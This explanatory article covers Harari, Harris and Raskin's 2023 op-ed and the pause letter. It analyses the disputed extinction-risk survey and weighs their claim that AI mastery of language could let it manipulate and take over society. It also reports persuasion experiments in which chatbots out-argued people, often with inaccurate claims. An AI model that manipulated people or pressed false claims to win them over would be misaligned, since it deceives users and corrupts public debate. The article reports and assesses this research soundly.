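# Yuval Noah Harari's 2023 call to slow AI: the New York Times op-ed with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, and the pause letter

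## March 2023: the authors, the two texts and Harari's part in each

In March 2023 the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari put his name to two public appeals to slow down artificial intelligence (AI). One was an op-ed in The New York Times, which he wrote with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two American critics of social media. The other was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has campaigned on large-scale risks from technology since 2014. It asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Harari signed this pause letter but did not write it. The two texts appeared less than a week apart, and reporters soon covered them together, as in TechPlugged's *Tech Leaders and AI Experts Call for Six-Month Pause* (2023).

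### The three authors

Harari teaches at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and became famous with *Sapiens*, a history of humankind. His books have sold more than 40 million copies, according to Next Big Idea Club's *UNSTOPPABLE US*. He had discussed AI before 2023, mostly as a way of knowing people. In a 2020 Davos appearance included in his profile on AI for Good, a United Nations platform, he argued that anyone with enough biological knowledge, computing power and data could "hack" human beings. He and Harris had discussed the same worry in a joint interview for WIRED in 2018. The op-ed also uses the word "hack", but it warns of a threat to language and, through language, to a whole civilisation.

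Harris used to be Google's design ethicist, and Lester Holt introduced him that way on American television that spring in the interview *Video Link*. He and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit first known for criticising social media, and they brought that criticism to a very large audience in the 2020 Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Raskin was head of user experience at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, according to his biography at DWeb Camp (2023). He also helps to lead the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to try to decode animal communication.

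### ChatGPT and GPT-4

All three were reacting to large language models, AI systems that companies train on very large amounts of text to produce and respond to language. In the basic training exercise, engineers remove words from a sentence and have the model predict them, or have it predict the words that come next. They repeat this across much of the text on the internet, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to improve its predictions. Since 2017 engineers have used one design, the transformer, to do the same with images and sound, which they cut into small pieces and arrange in sequence like words.

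The two appeals differ on whether to slow training, when a company builds a model, or deployment, when it releases the finished model for people to use.

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Harris told audiences that it reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model that accepts images as well as text. *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, WIRED's report on the pause letter, describes GPT-4 as scoring highly on many academic tests but still making trivial logical mistakes.

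### From a private talk to the op-ed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 9 March 2023 | Harris and Raskin give their talk "The A.I. Dilemma" in San Francisco |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date at the head of the pause letter |
| 24 March | The New York Times publishes the op-ed; a podcast version of the talk comes out the same day |
| 28–29 March | The pause letter becomes public |
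| 5 April | The Center for Humane Technology posts a video of the talk |

The last row often causes confusion because most people who know the talk know it from the video, which came out after both the op-ed and the letter. The talk itself predates both. Harris and Raskin (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, date it to a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers on 9 March, five days before GPT-4's release. They also took their slides to heads of institutions and large media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, according to the notes for the podcast version, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023). When the centre posted the video, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), in April, it added an appeal to viewers to call their political representatives and ask for hearings on AI risk.

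Much of the op-ed was already in the talk. Harris and Raskin began the talk with a survey of AI researchers about human extinction and asked the audience who would board a plane if half its engineers gave it such odds of crashing, the same example that opens the op-ed. They called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI and language models the second. They compared AI with drugs and aircraft, which companies must test before the public uses them, and responded to the worry that America would lose to China if it slowed down. These points are all also in the op-ed, though some are toned down. Raskin told the audience that 2024 would be "the last human election", whereas in the op-ed humans might no longer be running the presidential race by 2028.

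Before the op-ed, Raskin had quoted "our friend Yuval Harari" in the talk as saying that AI is to the "virtual and symbolic world" what nuclear weapons are to the physical one. Harari probably wrote the op-ed's passages on Descartes's demon, Plato's cave and the Buddhist idea of Maya, three old images of people trapped in illusion. They have no counterpart in the talk, but they reappear at greater length in *AI And The Future Of Humanity* (Harari, 2023), a lecture he gave alone five weeks after the op-ed. The lecture doesn't mention the plane or the survey from the op-ed's famous opening, which suggests that the opening came from Harris and Raskin. Harari also borrowed from Raskin. He told his listeners that nuclear weapons cannot produce more powerful nuclear weapons while AI can produce more powerful AI, a point Raskin had made on 9 March.

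The Times published the finished op-ed, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), online as *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. The pills come from the film *The Matrix*, whose hero must choose between a comfortable illusion (blue) and the truth (red). According to the rest of the headline, the blue ones have run out. The print headline was "If We Don't Master A.I., It Will Master Us". News outlets picked up the op-ed within hours. Fortune's website published Mollman (2023), *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’*, that same afternoon, with the op-ed's claim about language in the headline.

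Harari and colleagues wrote that companies should not entangle systems of GPT-4's power with billions of lives faster than cultures can absorb them. The first step, they wrote, was "to buy time". They did not say how long, and they objected to deployment. In San Francisco, Harris had explicitly asked for slower public release and added, "This is not about stopping the research." The op-ed does not mention FLI or its letter.

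### How FLI made the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March but became public about a week later. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, published TIME's report at 04:01 UTC on 29 March, which was 00:01 in New York and still the evening of 28 March in California. Some accounts, including The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, give 22 March as the release date, and FLI has encouraged this by counting the six months from that day. Readers of the op-ed on 24 March therefore saw Harari's argument before the letter was public.

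The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained who wrote the letter in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March. FLI staff wrote it after consulting AI experts and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, who heads the Mila research institute in Montreal, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook. The other signatories, FLI wrote, "only found out about the letter when asked to sign". FLI did not name the NGO heads, so Harris or Raskin may have been among them. Harari almost certainly learned of the letter only when asked to sign, since his own organisation, Sapienship, is a company rather than an NGO. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who is FLI's president, helped to lead the effort, according to Albergotti's *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023).

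An earlier draft also mistakenly described GPT-5 as already in training. OpenAI told WIRED that this was untrue, and the phrase does not appear in the final letter. Anyone who agreed to sign based on that draft agreed to a slightly different text from the one FLI published.

The list of signatories had worse problems. FLI had shared the letter under embargo, so journalists and others could read it early if they kept it private until a set hour. Somebody posted it on social media before then, and pranksters began adding signatures. The most awkward was that of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, because it made him appear to be asking his own company to pause. Anthony Aguirre, then FLI's vice-president, told Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake and that FLI had tightened its checks. Altman's name then appeared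 again after the embargo had lifted, and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared near the top. Other false entries included the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly opposed the letter. FLI stopped showing new names while it caught up on checking them.

Harari's signature was real. Tegmark vouched for it to Gorrell while the false names were still circulating, and FLI stated that every signature at the top of the list was genuine. The copy of the letter in the e-Discovery Team's *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (2023) lists him fifth, after Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Wozniak had also introduced Harris and Raskin on stage on 9 March. The letter had more than 1,800 signatures by Friday 31 March, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*,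 and later passed 31,000.

Even a genuine signature did not necessarily mean full agreement with the letter. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, signed but told WIRED that he did not agree with everything in it and was not personally concerned about existential dangers. Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University asked FLI to remove his name a day after adding it. FLI said that not all signatories agreed with the letter "a hundred percent". What Harari meant by signing therefore has to be judged from his own statements.

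### What Harari said about signing

Harari said very little about the letter that spring; his statements were mostly about the danger of AI. Bengio, by contrast, explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he had signed to alert the public that AI development was accelerating at the expense of caution and ethics.

The closest thing to an explanation of why Harari signed the letter comes from an interview he gave The Telegraph in April. Oration Speakers, an agency that books lecturers, summarised the interview and wrote, in its own words, that his concerns about AI were "why he added his name". According to the summary, he worried that AI can make decisions by itself, can manipulate public debate, could do terrible harm in the hands of authoritarian governments at war, and might put millions out of work. These concerns don't explain why a pause should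 last six months or begin with whatever comes after GPT-4. The agency also described the letter as a request for a moratorium on research into software like ChatGPT, which is broader than what FLI wrote.

Harari made his case in an essay that The Economist published on 28 April and in a lecture on 29 April at the Frontiers Forum, a science conference in Montreux, Switzerland. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the essay, which shares several passages with the lecture. Harari did not mention the pause letter in the lecture. He wanted governments to immediately ban the public release of "any more revolutionary AI tools before they are made safe". He added that he did not mean stopping all research, and he compared AI with viruses, which laboratories may study as long as they don't let them out.

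Harari's proposed ban differed considerably from the letter he had signed a month earlier. In that letter, FLI asked companies to stop training stronger models for a fixed period, whether or not they meant to release them. Harari's ban had no end date and would have let a company keep building in private. He held the same position in July, when he told a United Nations summit that the world should slow the deployment of AI and not its development, as The Sociable's *‘While we are learning to use AI’* (2023) reported.

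The two positions agree on the need for time. When a questioner in Montreux asked how anyone could regulate AI, Harari answered that "we first need time" to work out which rules were needed. On 24 May he appeared by video link with Bengio at a business conference in Montreal. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI* introduces both men as signatories and quotes Harari calling AI an existential risk and adding that "what we need most of all is time". This echoes the op-ed's phrase about buying time, and it is probably the best guess at why he signed, though he never quite said so. A halt in training would also delay the next release, giving institutions some of the months he thought they needed.

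In September, when the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute collected statements from the letter's best-known signatories, including Harari, in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Harari asked readers to imagine hearing that a fleet of intelligent aliens was on its way to Earth. He then wrote that six months earlier "some of the world's leading AI experts warned us" that such an intelligence was coming from our own laboratories. He counted himself among those warned, and he did not mention a pause.

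## The claim that half of AI experts saw a 10 percent risk of extinction

The op-ed opens with an imagined plane that, according to half the engineers who built it, has a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. Harari, Harris and Raskin then wrote that a 2022 survey on AI risk had gone to over 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". They said half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction, or of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", from future AI. This is the op-ed's only statistic, and within weeks several critics called it false or misleading.

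### What the researchers answered

The statistic comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a small research project in Berkeley. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, ran the survey with Ben Weinstein-Raun. They emailed about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and got 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%. Each respondent received a random selection of the questions so the survey could cover more topics.

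Three of the questions matter here. The broadest, the outcomes question, went to respondents generally. It told them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then to divide 100% among five long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". "Extremely bad" might include disasters well short of extinction, so AI Impacts added two narrower questions in 2022 and gave them to separate random groups. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the later journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the numbers of answers.

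| Question | What respondents gave a probability for | Answers in 2022 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | An "extremely bad" long-run effect of machines that outperform humans at everything | 559 | 5% |
| Extinction | "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 149 | 5% |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same | 162 | 10% |

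On the outcomes question, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad", and 25% gave it no chance. Grace (2023) noted in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that 9% of respondents put the chance at 50% or more, up from 3% in a similar survey in 2016. These high answers raised the average to 14%, well above the median. The average for "extremely good" was higher, at 24%.

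The median answer to the control question was twice the median for extinction from AI in general. This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two. AI Impacts suggested that the result could be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or a known bias that makes a specific story seem more likely than a vague one. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* adds that the median is close to the divide between 5% and 10%, so a few different answers could move it from one to the other.

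The op-ed's "half" matches the control question, on which 81 of the 162 people answered 10% or more. But Harari and colleagues left out the part about control and described the result in nearly the same words as the extinction question, whose median answer was 5%.

If the 162 respondents were a random draw from the researchers willing to take such a survey, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162), or about 8 percentage points either way. The true share among those researchers would then probably lie between 42% and 58%. The 81 who answered 10% or more make up 1.9% of the 4,271 people whom AI Impacts contacted, but that percentage is a poor estimate of opinion because it treats everyone who never saw the question as someone who would have answered below 10%.

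### The argument over the sample

In *The AI Dilemma's Panic-as-a-Business*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt (2023), a communications researcher who writes about panics over technology, accused Harris and Raskin on 26 April of frightening people with "dubious survey stats". She made her full case in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had fact-checked the claim and noted that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher". Weiss-Blatt wrote that it was quite a stretch to turn 81 people, some of them students, into half of all AI researchers. She also objected that the questions were vague and gave no time frame, and that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey. She asked The New York Times to correct the op-ed, but a copy printed on 30 April shows the sentence unchanged.

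Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* went further and divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 invitations to get a "response rate" of 4%.

The technology journalist Kara Swisher put a similar objection to Harris in person during an interview. According to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*, she told him that the number rested on one question, which about 150 people had answered, in a survey without peer review. Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey." His reply concedes much of the objection, since the op-ed relies on a single survey. The interview probably took place after the op-ed was published. Center for Humane Technology's *Feed Drop* (2023) presented it as recent when the centre re-released it on 2 June, more than two months after the op-ed. The Daily Beast instead says Harris co-wrote the op-ed weeks after the interview,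 which would mean he used the figure knowing its weakness.

Grace answered the critics at length in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her main point is that the small numbers came from random assignment, not from respondents skipping the extinction questions. Most respondents never saw a given version because the team had randomly sent them another one. A random subset is smaller than the full group but no more biased. This refutes Sundin's 4%, which counts people who were never asked a question as having refused to answer it.

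Most of her figures are from the 2023 survey, however, and not all of her points apply to the 2022 survey. AI Impacts used random assignment in both years. But her statement that nearly everyone answered some version of an extinction question isn't true of 2022, when the extinction and control questions together had 311 answers from 738 respondents. Her answer to the worry that unconcerned people gave up halfway doesn't apply to 2022 either. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, but Grace and colleagues report that only 73% did in 2022.

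On the outcomes question, about 268 of 559 respondents gave at least 10%, and another 179 people started the survey but have no answer recorded. The share would be 36% if all 179 had answered below 10%, and 61% if they had all answered 10% or more. Neither extreme is likely, so "nearly half" is a reasonable description of the people who took part.

It is harder to know whether the respondents resemble the 83% who did not take part. Grace's best evidence is again from 2023, when respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everybody else. There is less evidence for 2022. The invitations described the topic broadly without mentioning risk, and the team paid $50 to people who completed the final round. Grace also tried different logos on the emails, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),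 a group known for warning about extinction from AI. The logos made no clear difference to response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

Weiss-Blatt's complaint about funding concerns motive. MIRI was AI Impacts' fiscal sponsor, meaning it handled money earmarked for the project rather than paying from its own general funds. AI Impacts had also received money from donors associated with effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI an extinction risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported similar suspicions about the 2023 survey's wording. Grace replied in the FAQ that funding for this work had been easy to find and that much of it went on paying respondents to reduce bias. The critics have not shown how the donors changed any result. The concern about wording is fair, but researchers could test it by asking the question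 differently and comparing the answers.

### Asking again in 2023

Grace and her colleagues ran a broader survey in October 2023, inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two. They got 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those they contacted. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results of both surveys in 2025, so the complaint that they lacked peer review no longer applies.

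On the control question, 51% of 661 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, which nearly matches the op-ed's figure and is based on four times as many answers. The share was 47% on the extinction question and 41% on a new version that asked about extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years. The outcomes question had the lowest share, 38%, down from 48% the year before. The share therefore varied by 13 points depending on the question's wording, and the op-ed used the wording that produced the highest share.

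AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In June 2026 Grace's FAQ still described those results as "coming soon".

Harari and colleagues reported the respondents' fears roughly right but described the respondents badly. "Half of those surveyed", after "over 700", suggests that some 370 people gave this answer, when 81 did. AI Impacts had also selected people for having published at a conference, whether they worked for a leading AI company, a university or neither. Raskin had described the result more accurately shortly before the op-ed, in the NBC interview summarised in *Video Link*, when he said that nearly half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". That matches the outcomes question, which more than three times as many people answered.

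### Is it like a plane?

The plane comparison has a separate problem that even a perfect survey would not fix. The day after the op-ed came out, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called the comparison "wildly misleading" in a Twitter thread. Giansiracusa (2023) wrote that engineers estimate the chance of a crash from well-understood physics and a lot of data, while the AI estimates were "just made-up numbers". He also thought that AI experts had a motive to exaggerate, because talk of doom makes their technology look powerful, whereas no airline gains by telling passengers that flying is dangerous.

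His point about the numbers is strong, and the people who ran the survey partly agree. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that answers that change with the wording are an unreliable guide to the truth. They cite a 2022 forecasting project in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among forecasters with strong track records. In another experiment by the same project, members of the public gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that AI researchers would shift like that, because someone who means one in a million and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5.

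The charge of self-interest is less convincing against researchers who had published conference papers and were filling in an anonymised questionnaire than against a chief executive raising money. A quarter of those who answered the outcomes question also put the chance of the worst result at zero.

Other critics objected more to the dramatic presentation than to the data. Steven Levy of WIRED had watched Harris and Raskin present their case in New York. According to The Daily Beast, his article "How to Start an AI Panic" compared the tone of their earlier film, *The Social Dilemma*, to that of *Reefer Madness*, a notoriously alarmist 1930s film about marijuana.

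The op-ed's plane comparison also differs from the survey in several ways. Engineers can inspect a plane they have built, but AI Impacts asked respondents about systems that did not exist yet. Sundin compared this to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. A flight lasts some hours, whereas the 2022 questions had no end date, so a 10% chance applied to all of future history. The plane's crash kills everyone, while the questions also covered permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. Grace cautions that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead if respondents had other catastrophes in mind. The passengers in the op-ed have nothing to gain from boarding, but the median respondent thought an extremely good outcome twice as likely as an extremely bad one.

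The intuition that a 10% chance of killing everybody is far too high still holds, even if the estimate is rough. Grace argues more modestly that the survey disproves the common claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that this is reason enough to investigate.

Some of the people building the most advanced systems have since given their own odds. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to the Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He is much closer than a typical conference author to the engineers in the op-ed's airplane analogy, and he gave a time frame, but his estimate is only one person's view.

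Researchers who take the risk seriously may still not want the slowdown the op-ed asked for. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 39% a faster one.

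## The argument that mastery of language gives AI power over society

The op-ed's case for slowing down doesn't depend on the survey. Harari, Harris and Raskin spent most of it on an argument about language, which holds or fails whatever AI researchers think about extinction. Harari and colleagues did not number its steps, but they run roughly like this:

1. Human culture runs on language. Laws, money, gods, nations, friendships and computer code all come out of it.
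2. AI can now produce and manipulate language, whether as words, sounds or images.
3. AI can therefore reshape law, money and religion from the inside. It needs no robots or brain implants, because it could get humans to do any shooting "just by telling us the right story".
4. AI may come to do this better than any human, as it already plays chess better. It can exploit people's biases and form intimate relationships with them.
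5. People see the world through their culture, so if AI produces the culture they may not notice the illusion.
6. Democracy is a conversation. When AI corrupts the language, the conversation breaks down and democracy fails.

Five weeks later, Harari expanded on several steps of the argument in an essay for The Economist, published under the headline *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation*. The Israeli news site Ynetnews reprinted it as *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*. On the first step, he wrote that human rights are not in our DNA and that more than 90% of money is just information on computers. He attributed money's value to the stories that bankers, finance ministers and cryptocurrency promoters tell about it.

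Harari's example of intimacy with AI was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after publicly claiming in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Harari thought the claim was probably false, but he was struck that Lemoine had risked a lucrative job for a chatbot. He also expected people to start consulting a single AI adviser as an all-knowing "oracle" instead of using search engines and newspapers.

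### The reception

Much of the reaction was short and rude. According to The Daily Beast, Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic called the op-ed "bananas", and the technology researcher Jathan Sadowski, who describes himself as a neo-Luddite, saw "three idiots telling scary sci-fi stories about AI with flashlights under their chins". The Daily Beast also complained that Anne Applebaum of The Atlantic and Mehdi Hasan of MSNBC shared the op-ed uncritically, though sharing an article is weak evidence of agreeing with it. The South African technology site Stuff praised Harari, saying that when he writes, "it is as if the world's conscience is speaking".

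Giansiracusa, the mathematician who objected to the plane comparison, went through the op-ed almost line by line. He loved the passage on democracy as conversation and called its conclusions about what to do "spot on". But he rejected most of the reasoning in between as hype and thought it amounted to free advertising for the technology companies.

### From writing text to running institutions

The third step is the weakest. Laws consist of language, but a well-written statute has no force until a legislature passes it and courts apply it. A central bank's announcement moves markets because of who issued it, and a chatbot could write the same sentence without anyone reacting. Harari named Sam Bankman-Fried, Elizabeth Holmes and Bernie Madoff as people who created little value but told stories extremely well. Their stories brought in billions of dollars, but courts later convicted all three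 of fraud, so institutions can also check a story.

Computer code is the exception because a machine carries out the instructions written in a program, so an AI that writes good code can act on a bank's systems without persuading anybody. Code is probably the best justification for the word "hack", yet the op-ed only mentions it in a list.

Another gap in the argument is that the op-ed describes AI itself as seizing the "master key" to civilisation. Giansiracusa objected that autonomy and careful planning had "snuck into" what began as a claim about fluency. He expected chatbots to serve the profits of the companies selling them, much as social media algorithms do, so he thought the real question was whose interests they would serve.

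The economist Pierre Lemieux made a related point on Econlib in May 2023, in a reply to the Economist essay. He found Harari's argument more sophisticated than the usual Luddite scare and recast it as one race to build something like intelligence and another to educate the public well enough to resist robots or "the tyrants who would use them". Lemieux feared that the builders would win. But he thought government control of AI would hand the technology to those tyrants, and he preferred that individuals, companies and governments share it.

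*Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right*, a pro-regulation article published in the newsletter The Connector in April 2023, also accuses Harris and Raskin of dwelling on the power of tools and neglecting the power of states and corporations.

These critics have a good point, and it fits later experiments in which researchers, rather than the AI, chose which side each chatbot argued for. That weakens the case that AI will seize control, but democracy is still at risk because a government or company with a very persuasive AI could do much of the damage that Harari feared.

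### Can AI out-argue people?

Giansiracusa's best objection to the fourth step was that a speaker has to see how people respond in order to manipulate them. Donald Trump could watch his crowds, and Google knows which advertisements people click, but GPT-4 had no way to track what anyone did after a conversation.

Researchers have since supplied some of that feedback. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models that tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The team then used 56,283 conversations to train another model to predict which replies would change minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the predictor picked the one it expected to be most persuasive.

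This added 2.3 points to the effect of the open models they tested. One model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, matching GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. The method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their draft replies differed less from one another. Giansiracusa was right about GPT-4 as OpenAI released it, but engineers could partly remove the obstacle he described.

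He also objected to the chess comparison, since chess has fixed rules and nobody can define what winning at art or religion would mean. Persuasion is easier to measure, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested humans and AI at it in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People exchanged messages with a human or an AI about a British policy question, usually for about 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in their views with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

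| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers from an online persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Chose the issues; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Returning elite debaters | About eight further hours of coaching, using the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
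| AI | Instructions to argue with information | 13–14 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions, and the best performers could win £1,000. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average, so the chess comparison has held up in this narrow contest.

The AI led in the experiment mostly because it wrote more and replied faster. In the op-ed, Harari, Harris and Raskin had instead imagined an intelligence that exploits the "weaknesses, biases and addictions of the human mind". The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, the coached debaters matched it, and the number of checkable factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12.

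In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, did worse than the simple instruction. Harari had warned in The Economist that AI could "hone its messages so precisely" that it would stand a good chance of influencing us, but giving the models personal information about participants made them only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

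Factual claims were the most persuasive, but many of them were wrong. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues rated about 30% of the AI's claims inaccurate in the most persuasive set-ups, against 16% on average. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. This is some of the best support for the op-ed's fifth step, that people may not notice, although failing to notice a false statistic is much less serious than living behind a "curtain of illusions".

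It also bears on the first rule that Harari proposed in The Economist, which would require AI to disclose that it is AI. People may have a right to know this, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Perceived bias may reduce persuasion more than a label does. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model is less persuasive when people see it as biased.

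### How much would this change outside an experiment?

Views about well-known politicians move less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot raised support for its candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai note that this is more than the average political advertisement achieves. The points measure strength of support rather than the share of voters who changed sides, and someone who moves from 20 to 23 would still vote the same way. On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, where fewer people presumably had firm views, the effect reached double digits.

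Most of the effect also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

An Econlib reader anticipated this problem in 2023. In the comments under his article, Lemieux had suggested that a hundred million bots repeating a claim could make it seem more believable. The reader replied, "Attention is scarce, not text," and later asked how a bot would get anyone to listen. The reader's argument is more convincing about swarms of bots, because few people would spend 14 minutes debating policy with a stranger's chatbot unless someone paid them. But hundreds of millions of people already choose to talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, which makes Harari's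 "oracle" a more plausible route to influence than his armies of fake people.

The op-ed's prediction that AI would "gush out a flood of new cultural artifacts" has come true in music. The streaming service Deezer (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reported in October that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, but that these made up only 1–3% of streams. Deezer keeps such tracks out of its recommendations, so listeners' taste explains only part of their low share. The share might be very different on a platform that promoted them.

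The effect of intimacy is harder to judge. In another of the 2026 experiments, an AI and professional canvassers each asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7, and people rated the AI as more empathetic. But Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect either effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. The participants were talking to strangers, though, and the researchers point out that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship. A chatbot that somebody has confided in for a year might therefore be much more persuasive than these figures suggest. Lemoine's story makes that believable, but it is only one case.

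Giansiracusa had also doubted the op-ed's claim of "exponential" progress, because many curves that look exponential flatten out. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training computation makes a model about 1.6 points more persuasive, and a hundred times as much adds 3.2 points, so exponential growth in computing produces steady, modest gains. How a company refines a model after its initial training can matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points.

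### Social media as the precedent

Harari and colleagues wrote that humanity had already lost its "first contact" with AI. Social media algorithms only chose which posts people saw, but according to the op-ed they increased polarisation, undermined mental health and "unraveled democracy". Giansiracusa thought this part powerful and beautifully put. However, Harari and colleagues presented these effects as settled while researchers were still testing them.

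Four months later, academics working with Meta published experiments from the 2020 US election. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months. They cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources to 36% for one group, compared with 54% for the other. They found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims.

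IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) summarises a companion experiment in which researchers showed Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

These results count against the op-ed, but less than they seem to. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* cautions that stable political attitudes rarely respond to short-term product changes. A deeper problem, raised in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, is that people may write more angry posts if an algorithm rewards them, and changing the feed of a few thousand users doesn't change what everyone else has learned to post.

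Evidence also suggests that switching a feed algorithm on can have a different effect from switching it off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta experiment. Switching it on for users of the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction. Users had started following conservative activists whom the algorithm showed them, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Neither change affected partisan hostility or life satisfaction.

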